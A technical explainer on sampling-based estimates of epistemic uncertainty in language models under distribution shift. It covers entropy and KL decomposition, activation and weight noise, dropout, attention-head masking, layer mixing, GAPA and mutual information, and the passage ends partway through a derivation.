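# Sampling-based estimates of epistemic uncertainty in language models under distribution shift

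## What epistemic uncertainty is, and why repeated sampling alone does not show it

A language model's epistemic uncertainty is the part of its uncertainty that comes from what the model has not learned, and that more data or a better model could reduce. It matters because a model can sound just as fluent when it has no basis for its answer. Questions it has no basis for answering become more common as inputs drift away from the training data. One family of methods runs the model many times with a small random change each time, such as random numbers added to its hidden activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output). These methods treat the spread of the outputs as a sign of missing knowledge.

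### Next-token prediction, entropy and KL divergence

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. These probabilities are its predictive distribution. To produce an answer, a program repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same answer. Sampling picks tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. A setting called temperature (T) sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them to sum to one. For two tokens, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

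Different token strings can express the same answer. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) follow the common practice of grouping strings by meaning, so "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as the same answer to a question about France's capital. The quantities below apply to both tokens and grouped answers.

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

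H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is in nats. Two outcomes with probability 0.5 each have an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the maximum for two outcomes. The entropy is 0.33 nats when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and zero when they are 1 and 0.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a prediction q lies from a distribution p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

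The KL divergence between the true probabilities and the prediction is zero only when the two are identical. If the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 and the prediction is 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51 nats. Swapping them gives 0.37 nats, so the order matters.

If answers follow a true distribution p\* and the model predicts p, the average of the penalty −log p(y), known as the cross-entropy, equals H(p\*) + KL(p\*‖p). Tomov and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy term H(p\*), which no model can lower because it depends only on the true distribution. They define epistemic uncertainty as the KL term, which is the penalty added because the model predicts p instead of p\*.

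### Two prompts with the same prediction

In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) derive "aleatoric" from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. They caution that the distinction makes sense only within a stated model of the situation. For example, a coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict it better than chance, and the same uncertainty would then be epistemic.

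The dataset in *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Royalists and Parliamentarians are both correct answers. Suppose the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Now suppose an invented prompt asks which side won a certain small skirmish in that war. The Royalists won, but the only record is in a county archive that was never in the training data. The model has no basis for choosing and again gives each side 0.5.

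Suppose also that people who are asked for a faction name give the two names equally often. On the factions prompt, the true distribution is 0.5 and 0.5, its entropy is log 2, and the KL divergence is zero, so the model has nothing left to learn. On the skirmish prompt, the true distribution is 1 and 0, its entropy is zero, and the KL divergence is log 2. The cross-entropy is log 2 in both cases, but it is entirely aleatoric for the factions and entirely epistemic for the skirmish.

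If we draw a hundred answers from the model for each prompt, both sets will contain roughly fifty Royalists and fifty Parliamentarians. A thousand draws would only bring the frequencies closer to 0.5, because sampling from a fixed model can recover no more than its existing predictive distribution. Changing the temperature reshapes both distributions in the same way, so it does not distinguish the prompts either.

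Good calibration does not make repeated sampling reveal epistemic uncertainty. A model is calibrated if, among all the cases where it gives an answer a 70% probability, the answer is right 70% of the time. A model that knows nothing about a thousand skirmishes and splits evenly between the possible answers for each can be perfectly calibrated. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which a model ignores its context and always predicts the overall frequency of each token. This model is fully calibrated, but it uses none of the information in the context.

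Tomov and colleagues prove this in general. For any prediction p over K answers, the true distribution could be p itself, in which case the epistemic uncertainty is zero. The true distribution could also put all its probability on the answer with the lowest probability under p. That probability is at most 1/K, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least log K. Any score computed from p alone has the same value in both cases.

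Sampling still does well on many benchmarks, and the same paper explains why. Most test questions have exactly one right answer, so the aleatoric term is zero. If the entropy over two answers is at least 0.33 nats, neither can have a probability above 0.9. The right answer's probability is then at most 0.9, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least −log 0.9, or about 0.1 nats. High entropy on such questions therefore implies missing knowledge. Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. If the model's average loss is small, low entropy implies low epistemic uncertainty with high probability.

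Goloburda and colleagues measured what happens when that condition fails. They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, using 539 matched sets of questions with one version that has a single right answer and another that accepts any of several. They evaluated each score by discarding the most uncertain answers first and measuring how much the quality of the rest improved, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Averaged over the models, every score did worse on the questions with several right answers. The result for semantic entropy, the entropy of sampled answers grouped by meaning, fell from 0.589 to 0.429. The result for asking the model to state its confidence in words fell from 0.611 to 0.262. Accuracy was similar on both versions, so harder questions do not explain the drop. It occurs because N equally good answers each have a probability of 1/N, so a score based on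 −log p rises to log N even for a model that has learned them all.

These scores are still much better than those of a random ordering. Tomov and colleagues report near-random performance on their own ambiguous datasets, but they define epistemic uncertainty as distance from an estimated distribution of true answers, whereas Goloburda and colleagues count each answer as correct or incorrect. The two sets of figures are therefore not directly comparable.

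Underspecified questions fit neither category well. More training data would not reveal which of several people a user means by "the president", though asking the user would. Goloburda and colleagues found that models mostly chose one reading and answered it consistently, so the scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

A model can also be consistently wrong. If it assigns the Parliamentarians a probability of 0.99 on the skirmish prompt, nearly every sample repeats the same error. The entropy is then only 0.06 nats, while the KL divergence is 4.6 nats.

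### Averaging over plausible models

The Bayesian remedy is to stop relying on a single model. Many settings of the parameters θ would explain the training data D about equally well, and the posterior p(θ|D) gives each setting its weight. The prediction becomes an average over all of them:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

The training text mentions both factions thousands of times, so any model that fits it will give them equal probability on the factions prompt. The text does not determine the answer to the skirmish prompt, so models that fit it equally well can disagree. One might give the Royalists 0.9 and another 0.1. Their average is still 0.5, so sampling from the average would again hide the disagreement. Detecting it requires comparing the individual models' predictions, and mutual information is the usual measure of how much they differ.

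This depends on the plausible models guessing differently. If every one of them splits its guesses evenly on the skirmish, they agree perfectly, and comparing them does not reveal that they lack the knowledge. There is some evidence that real models do differ in cases where one model's own samples give little warning of an error. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) pooled several datasets and examined the 5% of cases with the lowest aleatoric scores, which measure how much one model's samples vary. Even in that group, models disagreed significantly more on wrong answers than on right ones.

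Computing the integral is infeasible for all but very small networks, so practical methods approximate the posterior with a few models.

To build a deep ensemble, engineers train the same architecture several times, with different random starting weights and usually a different order of training data, then run every member on each input. *ALIEN* (2025), a paper on text classification, uses five members and reduces training by giving them a shared pretrained network, with new random weights only in the layers on top. For a large language model, five fully separate members require five pretraining runs and five models to store and serve. Outsiders often cannot train such an ensemble, whatever their budget, because developers keep the training data private. Training one model part of the way and then branching it into several takes less compute. However, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that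 members differ less when the branching happens later, and the ensemble relies on those differences to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one. Engineers normally disable it once training ends. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) leave it on and run the network repeatedly, so that each random selection of units acts as one model drawn from an approximate posterior. They justify this by proving that a network with dropout before every weight layer is equivalent to an approximation of a known Bayesian model, the deep Gaussian process. Their experiments covered regression and image classification.

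The proof concerns networks trained with dropout, but many popular language models, including the Llama family, have no dropout layers. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) added dropout to a model trained without it. Dropping 1% of the outputs in the upper feed-forward layers lowered accuracy on CSQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, from 70.11% to 67.50%. Adding small random numbers to the activations instead gave 70.83%. This accuracy makes activation noise usable on models as released, but it does not make the noise a sound approximation to the posterior, because the model was not trained with added noise either.

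### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and a stated reference set. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes accurate and consistent performance, with or without such shifts, in its definition of reliability. The reference set has to be named because an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to that set. For example, chess notation is unusual in a sample of web pages but ordinary in a chess archive.

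| Kind of shift | Reference set | Input in use |
|---|---|---|
| New topic | Customers' questions about bank accounts | A question about crop insurance |
| New format | Multiple-choice science questions | The same questions, answered in free text |
| New language or notation | English web pages | Molecules written as SMILES strings, or proofs in the Lean language |
| Facts later than training | Text collected up to December 2025 | A question about an election held in 2026 |

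Later facts differ from the other three because the question itself may be familiar. "Who is the prime minister?" may appear word for word in the training data, even though the right answer has changed since then. A method that looks for unfamiliar text would not flag it.

### Three targets, and how to score against them

Discussions of uncertainty under distribution shift tend to confuse unfamiliar inputs, wrong answers, and gaps in the model's knowledge. These often occur together, but any one can occur alone. In the table, the reference set consists of English quiz questions, some about dice and some about the English Civil War.

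| Case | Input unfamiliar | Answer wrong | Knowledge missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question in Welsh about the capital of France; the model answers correctly and reliably | Yes | No | No |
| A guess at the roll of a fair die; the model gives each face one sixth, and the sampled guess misses | No | Yes | No |
| The skirmish prompt; the model splits evenly and the sampled answer happens to be right | No | No | Yes |

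Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace several instances of this confusion to influential papers. One is the claim that epistemic uncertainty rises for inputs far from the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not. They consider such claims misleading because a model's uncertainty, its accuracy and the randomness in the data are separate quantities, and in general none is guaranteed to follow another. They conclude that uncertainty alone cannot show whether a model deserves trust, and that some check against outside evidence is needed.

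The usual check is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of positive cases caught against the share of negative cases wrongly flagged as the score threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two wrong answers, the positive cases here, have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Some papers, including Liu and colleagues', report the AUROC as a percentage.

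AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the cases, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged, and a high value does not mean that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of error. Interpreting it also requires knowing what counts as a positive case, because the same score can have one AUROC for wrong answers and a very different one for unfamiliar inputs. Evaluators can label wrong answers by marking them and unfamiliar inputs by recording where each came from, but they have no such label for missing knowledge. Tomov and colleagues approximate one by counting how often each valid answer occurs alongside its question in a body of text. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, they found 188 instances of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives a distribution of 0.67 and 0.33 to compare with a model's prediction. Most evaluations instead use wrong answers as a stand-in for missing knowledge.

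## Choosing the noise and where to add it

Activation noise turns one trained model into several slightly different ones. Liu and colleagues add a random vector to the activations in the upper layers. Their ablations separately vary the distribution of the noise, its size, the layers that receive it, and whether those layers share one vector.

### One noise draw, step by step

The language models in these experiments are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds its output to that vector. This running total is called the residual stream. Within a layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), also called a feed-forward block, processes each token's vector separately. In Llama-2-7B, each token's vector in the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates. The MLP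 expands them into 11,008 intermediate values, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to 4,096 values.

For one prompt, the procedure is:

1. Draw a noise vector ε whose entries are independent random numbers between 0 and α.
2. Run the model on the prompt. In every layer from L₁ to L₂, add ε to the MLP activations, so that the layers above work with the altered values.
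3. Pick the next token at temperature T, append it, and run the model again with the same ε. Continue until the answer is complete.
4. Draw a new ε and return to step 2, until there are K answers.
5. Calculate how much the K answers differ.

The main experiments use K = 10 and T = 0.5, with the entropy of the final answers as the measure of how much they differ. At T = 0, decoding is greedy, so any variation comes from the noise. At T = 0.5, ordinary sampling also makes the answers vary, so the entropy reflects both the noise and the sampling.

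Liu and colleagues implemented this with pyvene, an open-source library for changing activations during a run, and noticed no slowdown from the noise. The ten answers still require ten runs, and these runs can share less work than in ordinary sampling. A program normally processes the prompt once and stores what the attention blocks will need from it later. With noise, it can reuse the stored results only up to the first noisy layer. Above that, each altered model has to process the prompt itself, or the answer would come partly from the original model.

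### Why a fixed vector gives one altered model

Liu and colleagues are inconsistent about where in the MLP they add the noise vector. They describe perturbing individual neurons, but their algorithm draws a vector of the model's dimension, and in a later comparison they label the site "MLP output". In Llama-2-7B, that vector has 4,096 entries, which matches the MLP output but not the 11,008 neurons. Recording the site would help anyone reproducing the method, because the same α can have a different effect at each.

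Both sites lead to the same kind of altered model. Let a be the neurons' activations, W the matrix that compresses them, and b the bias, a constant vector that the block adds whatever its input. The block's output is Wa + b. With noise, it becomes:

At the output: (Wa + b) + ε = Wa + (b + ε)

At the neurons: W(a + ε) + b = Wa + (b + Wε)

In each case the noise changes only the bias, by an amount that does not depend on the input. The Llama models have no biases in these blocks, so b is zero before the noise is added. Running the model with ε is therefore the same as running a model with slightly different parameters, and K noise draws give K such models.

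Noise can also be added inside Llama's MLP, which applies a nonlinear function (SiLU) to one expanded copy of the input and multiplies the result by a second expanded copy, u. Noise ε added between these two operations contributes ε × u, coordinate by coordinate. This term is not a bias, because it depends on the input, but for a given draw of ε it is a fixed function of the input, so each draw still defines one model.

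This only works if ε stays the same for the whole answer. Suppose an answer about the skirmish names the winner twice. Half of the noise draws give the Royalists a probability of 0.9 at each mention, and the other half give them 0.1. For simplicity, assume the second mention does not depend on the first, given the noise. If the program keeps one draw for the whole answer, 82% of answers name the same side both times. If it redraws the noise before the second mention, only 50% do, because each mention is equally likely to name either side.

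If the program redraws the noise at every step and recomputes the whole text with it, each token is sampled from the prediction averaged over all noise draws. This hides the disagreement between the models that individual draws produce, so redrawing the noise has much the same effect as changing how the program samples tokens. A fixed draw keeps the same model throughout an answer, which lets that model's tendencies affect the whole answer.

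### The distribution of the noise

The noise in Liu and colleagues' main experiments is never negative. In their formula, each selected parameter ranges from its trained value to α above it. This puts the trained model at a corner of the range, although they describe the distribution as centred on the trained parameters.

A uniform number between 0 and α has a mean of α/2 and a standard deviation of α/√12, or about 0.29α. At α = 0.09, the mean is 0.045 and the standard deviation is 0.026. Every draw consists of a constant shift of 0.045 in each coordinate plus a random part centred on zero. The shift is the same in all K models, so it creates no disagreement by itself, but it moves them all away from the trained model and accounts for three quarters of the noise's mean square.

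Liu and colleagues briefly justify positive noise by saying that it preserves a negative shift in the activations. They also tested zero-centred noise of the same width on CSQA with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The AUROC for wrong answers was 70.72% without noise, 72.83% with positive noise and 72.27% with zero-centred noise. In their main results on CSQA, the 95% intervals range from about ±0.4 to ±1.0 points, so the 0.56-point gap between the two kinds of noise could easily be chance. Accuracy barely changed, at 72.11%, 72.52% and 72.22% respectively. Zero-centred noise also left accuracy intact at larger sizes. It looks like the safer default, because it keeps the samples centred on the trained model and reduces detection performance little or not at all.

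The constant shift may also behave differently in other architectures. Llama models rescale the residual stream before each block with RMSNorm, which divides by the vector's typical size. Many older transformers use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the vector's mean. If the noise enters at the MLP output, LayerNorm removes the part of the shift that is equal in all coordinates, leaving mainly the random part.

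The shape of the noise distribution seems to matter even less. Liu and colleagues replaced the uniform noise with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, limited to the range from 0 to α, at four noise sizes. The AUROCs for the two kinds of noise never differed by more than 0.19 points. However, the limits lie only 1.73 standard deviations from the mean, which rules out the most extreme 8% of Gaussian values. The test therefore compares two fairly similar distributions and does not cover noise with occasional large values, which the limits were meant to prevent.

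### The size of the noise

If α is too small, all K models give the same answers, and if it is too large, the noise damages the models and their answers differ for reasons unrelated to epistemic uncertainty. Liu and colleagues used validation questions to choose among six values from 0.01 to 0.11 for each combination of model and dataset. The datasets were CSQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TriviaQA (trivia questions).

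| Model | Layers with noise | α for GSM8K | α for CSQA | α for TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 12–18 of 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20–28 of 28 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Phi-3-mini | 20–30 of 32 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20–32 of 32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 20–32 of 32 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 25–40 of 40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

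The chosen values do not follow a simple rule. Mistral's value is smallest on TriviaQA and largest on CSQA, and the reverse is true for Llama-2-7B. A value chosen for one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the right value for another, which is a problem when the method is used on inputs that differ from the validation set.

Part of the problem is that α is an absolute number, while activations differ in scale between models. As an alternative, Liu and colleagues set the upper limit of the noise to 0.3 times the size of the activations in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, after tuning that ratio once on all three validation sets together. On GSM8K, the AUROC rose from 76.53% without noise to 79.94% with this ratio and 82.70% with a value chosen for that dataset. On CSQA, it rose from 70.72% to 71.86% with the shared ratio and 72.83% with the dataset-specific value. The shared ratio kept a little over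 half of the improvement from dataset-specific tuning on both datasets.

The best size also depends on the temperature. These are the AUROCs for Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K, in percent:

| Temperature | No noise | α = 0.01 | α = 0.03 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.07 | α = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 66.09 | 68.49 | 69.90 | 70.35 | 72.50 | 73.96 |
| 0.5 | 71.56 | 75.71 | 72.73 | 74.06 | 76.14 | 75.24 |
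| 0.8 | 72.43 | 77.56 | 77.22 | 77.67 | 78.78 | 79.03 |
| 1.0 | 72.34 | 77.12 | 77.68 | 78.34 | 78.14 | 78.22 |

At a temperature of 0.2, sampling alone produces little variety, and each increase in noise size improves the result. At 1.0, all five sizes give almost the same result. At 0.5, α = 0.03 does worse than both 0.01 and 0.05 for no obvious reason, so differences of two or three points between neighbouring sizes may have little to do with size.

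Liu and colleagues also extended the range of noise sizes to 0.2 on CSQA with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A band of moderate sizes improved both accuracy and detection over no noise, so the choice within that band need not be precise.

### Which layers, and whether they share one vector

Noise added at a lower layer passes through more of the network before the output, so a small change can grow more. In many transformers, the norm of the residual stream also tends to grow with depth, so a noise vector of a given size is a larger relative change in the lower layers.

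Liu and colleagues compared adding noise to layers 0–10, 10–20 and 20–32 on CSQA, using the best noise size α they found for each range. The upper layers did best with an α of 0.05, and the lower and middle layers with 0.01, the smallest value tried. Noise at any depth helped by a similar amount, raising the AUROC from 67.55% without noise to 70.03% in the lower layers, 69.68% in the middle layers and 69.10% in the upper layers.

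They attribute this experiment to Llama-2-7B-chat, but the value without noise matches their main result for Llama-2-13B-chat, not the 70.59% they report for the 7B model, so it is unclear which model the figures describe. Their comparison of MLP and attention noise has the same baseline. In that comparison, the AUROC was 69.95% with noise at the MLP output and 69.10% with noise at the attention output. The layer experiment also gives 69.10% for MLP noise in the upper layers, so the gap between MLP and attention noise is not good evidence that the MLP is the better site.

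All noisy layers receive the same ε. The reason is that each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where independent noise vectors partly cancel. Suppose nine layers each add noise at the MLP output, and each coordinate of the noise has a standard deviation of σ. If we ignore how later layers transform the noise, the totals are:

Same vector nine times: standard deviation 9σ

Nine independent vectors: standard deviation √9 × σ = 3σ

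Sharing the vector thus triples the random part of the total but doesn't change the constant shift from positive noise. This also supports the view that the noise is meant to be added at the MLP output. If it were added at the neurons, each layer's own matrix W would send the shared vector in a different direction, and the contributions would no longer point the same way.

On GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AUROC was 82.70% with the shared vector, 80.20% with independent vectors and 76.53% without noise. Liu and colleagues used α = 0.09 for both kinds of noise, so the independent noise was effectively much smaller. A fairer comparison would increase α for the independent vectors until the total noise matched, and the advantage of sharing might then shrink or disappear.

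### Noise that scales with the activations

Under small noise, a model's output scores change roughly in proportion to the noise. If J is the matrix of these sensitivities and Σ is the covariance of the noise, the covariance of the scores is approximately:

JΣJᵀ

The sensitivities J vary by input under every method. Liu and colleagues' method uses the same Σ for all inputs, so one input can produce more spread than another only if the network is more sensitive around it. Several other methods also vary Σ by input.

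Adding noise to the weights is one way to do this. Let h be the vector entering a layer, θᵢⱼ its weights, and ξᵢⱼ independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². The value for neuron i and the variance of its change are:

Σⱼ (θᵢⱼ + ξᵢⱼ) hⱼ = Σⱼ θᵢⱼ hⱼ + Σⱼ ξᵢⱼ hⱼ

Var(Σⱼ ξᵢⱼ hⱼ) = σ² Σⱼ hⱼ² = σ²‖h‖²

Doubling the incoming activations therefore doubles the standard deviation of the change. For two inputs h and h′, the covariance between the changes is σ² times their dot product, so one draw of weight noise affects similar inputs in similar ways and perpendicular inputs independently. By contrast, adding a vector to the activations changes both inputs identically.

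Liu and colleagues argue that weight noise and bias noise have similar effects, but their derivation makes two simplifications. It uses a single random number for every weight leading into a neuron, so the neuron's pre-activation changes by that number times the sum of the incoming activations. It then assumes this sum is similar for all inputs, which removes the dependence on the input that distinguishes weight noise from bias noise.

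How reasonable this is depends on the layer. RMSNorm gives the vectors entering an attention block or MLP a roughly constant length, so independent noise in the weights applied to them has an effect of roughly the same size for every input. The activations entering the MLP's output matrix, which maps them back into the residual stream, aren't normalized. They can be much larger for some inputs than others, and the effect of the weight noise grows with them.

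TokUR, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses this type of noise. In *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe TokUR as adding noise to the attention weight matrices and treating the results as a posterior over the parameters.

Dropout noise also scales with the activations. If the remaining units are rescaled as usual, dropout at rate p changes an activation hⱼ by a random amount with standard deviation |hⱼ|√(p/(1−p)). At a rate of 1%, this is about a tenth of the activation, or 0.01 for an activation of 0.1 and 1.0 for an activation of 10. Liu and colleagues' noise at α = 0.09 has a standard deviation of 0.026 for both. This difference may explain why forcing dropout on a model trained without it reduced accuracy while added noise did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout sometimes removes a unit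 the model depends on, whereas small added noise leaves the unit's information in place.

Even so, researchers continue to use dropout with language models. Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026), in *Distilling What Matters*, train a small student model to imitate a larger teacher, and use Monte Carlo dropout to calculate a BALD score for each model. They skip a training update when the teacher's score is high and the student's is low, each relative to that model's own earlier scores. Ranking each model's scores separately avoids comparing raw values between two models that may react to dropout very differently.

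### Masking attention heads

An attention block has several heads that each gather information from earlier tokens in their own way. Pruning studies found that many heads can be removed with little loss in performance. Kim and colleagues use this redundancy in Attention-Subnetwork Mutual Information (ASMI). A prediction should change little when a few heads are removed if several carry the information behind it, but it may change completely if it depends on one critical head.

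ASMI first produces one greedy answer. It then switches off each head in one layer with probability 0.15, runs the model over the finished answer, and records the prediction at every token. It does this with 40 random masks. Each mask applies to the whole answer, so it defines one altered model, just as a fixed ε does.

The mask removes a head's output but does not change the attention patterns of the remaining heads in that layer. Kim and colleagues do not scale up the remaining heads to compensate, arguing that the reduction is common to all masks and so creates no disagreement. That is true on average, but with 32 heads the number switched off has a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 2.0, so some masks weaken the block considerably more than others.

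Kim and colleagues use enough masks to make it at least 95% likely that every head is masked at least once. If each mask turns off a given head with probability p, the chance that the head is never masked in S draws is (1−p)ˢ. The chance that at least one of H heads is never masked is therefore at most H(1−p)ˢ. With H = 32, p = 0.15 and S = 40, this bound is 0.048. At p = 0.10, keeping it below 0.05 would take 62 masks.

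Because the noise enters at one layer and the answer is already fixed, the program computes everything below that layer only once. In a 36-layer model with 22 layers below the mask, 40 masks take about 16 times as much computation as one scoring run, compared with 40 times if every run started from the beginning. Kim and colleagues placed the mask at about 60% of the model's depth, which they chose from four candidates based on overall results on their benchmarks.

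The choice between attention and MLP noise also affects which failures a method could detect. Kim and colleagues expect head masking to work when the answer is in the supplied text, because attention heads carry information from that text. They expect it to fail for facts recalled from training, which, according to earlier studies, are stored mainly in the MLPs. If they are right, MLP noise is a more natural choice for questions without a source text. Liu and colleagues found no clear difference between the two sites, but they compared them only on CSQA, whose questions come with no passage.

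### Mixing layers within a single run

MC-FLUE, published in 2025, takes its samples from a single run of the model, whereas all the methods so far run at least part of it repeatedly. Gao, Gong and colleagues observe in *FLUE* that neighbouring layers in the middle and upper parts of a model often have very similar hidden states, the vectors each layer passes on. They select a group of consecutive layers whose hidden states have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 with one another, where 1 means the same direction.

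At each token, the method forms random weighted averages of these layers' vectors. It draws the weights separately for every coordinate from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that sum to one. In the paper, each coordinate acts as the score of one vocabulary token. The amount of noise depends on how much the layers' scores differ for the input. If three layers give a token scores of 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2, every average lies between 4.0 and 4.2, but if they give it 1, 4 and 7, the averages can fall anywhere from 1 to 7.

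The random weights apply to a single token position, so unlike a fixed ε, they do not define an altered model that generates a whole answer. The model also does not process the mixed vectors any further, so the method cannot show how a disturbance would grow in later layers.

Gao and colleagues justify the method by proving that its samples approach those of Monte Carlo dropout as the similarity between layers approaches 1 and the concentration of the Dirichlet distribution approaches infinity. But at infinite concentration all the weights are equal and the samples no longer vary, so the proof gives little support for the spread of the samples at the settings used in practice. The method also uses another model that learns to convert token scores into a score for the whole answer, so the complete system is not training-free.

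### Variance that grows with distance from stored data

Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA) estimates uncertainty without random changes inside the network. In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) calculate each activation's uncertainty from its distance to activations the model produced on a set of reference texts.

To prepare, the program runs the model once over the reference texts and stores the vectors that enter the nonlinear function in each selected layer. For Llama-3.2-3B, Bergna and colleagues collected about 12 million vectors per layer from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A clustering algorithm then groups the vectors and keeps only the centre of each cluster, up to 100,000 in their experiments. If each vector has 3,072 numbers, the model's hidden size, and each number takes two bytes, this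 reduces storage from about 74 gigabytes to 0.6 gigabytes per layer. Bergna and colleagues name memory as the method's main limitation.

When a new input arrives, the program finds the 50 stored centres nearest to its own vector z. It then treats each neuron's activation as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that becomes more certain near known points. The similarity between two vectors is:

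k(z, z′) = c² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here c² is the largest possible variance and ℓ is the distance over which similarity fades. Both come from simple statistics of the stored vectors, with no labels or further training. The general formula for the variance combines all 50 neighbours. With just one neighbour at distance r, and without the small constant added for numerical stability, it reduces to:

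c² (1 − exp(−r² / ℓ²))

The variance is zero when the new vector equals the stored one. It reaches 63% of c² at a distance of ℓ and 98% at 2ℓ. It hardly changes beyond 2ℓ, so the method can distinguish near vectors from far ones but can't rank the far ones by distance.

The Gaussian process has the original nonlinear function as its prior mean, and the stored examples are values of that same function, so conditioning on them doesn't change the mean of each activation. The model's most probable token therefore stays the same.

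The program then uses formulas to propagate the variances through the network to the output. In a linear layer, it multiplies each incoming variance by the square of its weight and adds the results. With weights of 2 and −1 and variances of 0.1 and 0.3, the outgoing variance is 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. At a nonlinear function, it multiplies the variance by the square of the local slope. These rules assume the neurons are independent, which can make the result badly wrong. If the two activations in the example were perfectly positively correlated, their effects would almost cancel and the true variance would be 0.007. Bergna and colleagues accept this error because tracking every pair of neurons would take too much memory.

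The result is a mean and a variance for each token's score. For language models, the program takes the 512 highest-scoring tokens, draws 512 random sets of scores for them and converts each set to probabilities. This sampling takes little compute because the network runs only once.

Liu and colleagues' method draws noise from the same distribution whether or not a question resembles the training data, so any difference in spread comes from the network's sensitivity. GAPA increases the variance as the activations move away from the stored ones, so an unfamiliar input can produce a high score even where the network is no more sensitive than usual. The drawback is that the score depends on which activations are stored. Bergna and colleagues treat OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, as out-of-distribution relative to WikiText-103, but acknowledge that it is probably familiar to Llama. Without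 the model's own training data, the distance measures how unusual an input is for the chosen reference texts, not for the model.

The methods differ as follows in what they require:

| Method | What is random | What must be tuned | Training data needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation noise | One vector per draw, the same for all tokens and noisy layers | Size, layers, temperature | No, but choosing the size takes validation questions with known answers |
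| Weight noise, as in TokUR | Numbers added to the weights | Size, choice of weight matrices | No |
| Dropout at test time | Which units are off | Dropout rate, layers | No, but its Bayesian justification assumes training with dropout |
| Head masking (ASMI) | Which attention heads are off in one layer | Layer, masking rate, number of masks | No |
| Layer mixing (MC-FLUE) | Weights for averaging layers, redrawn at each token | Similarity threshold, concentration of the weights | Not for sampling; yes for converting token scores into an answer score |
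| GAPA | Only the final token scores | Layers, number of stored centres and neighbours | Yes, unlabelled reference texts |

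## Computing mutual information from the perturbed predictions

Each noise draw gives a slightly different prediction for the next token, and mutual information (MI) measures how much these predictions disagree. The calculation uses only the predicted probabilities, so it works the same way for added noise, dropout, head masks and ensembles.

### The formula for one token

The predictions must be for the same position in the same text. If each altered model generates its own answer, the texts soon diverge and their next-token predictions are no longer comparable. One solution is to generate a single answer and run every altered model over it, as Kim and colleagues do with their head masks.

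Let pₛ be the prediction from draw s, with s running from 1 to S. The average prediction p̄ and the MI are:

p̄(y) = (1/S) Σₛ pₛ(y)

MI = H(p̄) − (1/S) Σₛ H(pₛ)

The entropy of the average, H(p̄), is the total uncertainty. Subtracting the mean entropy, which measures how uncertain the altered models are individually, leaves the uncertainty that comes from disagreement among the models.

MI also equals the mean KL divergence from each prediction to the average. For one draw, the divergence is:

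KL(pₛ‖p̄) = Σ pₛ(y) log pₛ(y) − Σ pₛ(y) log p̄(y) = −H(pₛ) − Σ pₛ(y) log p̄(y)

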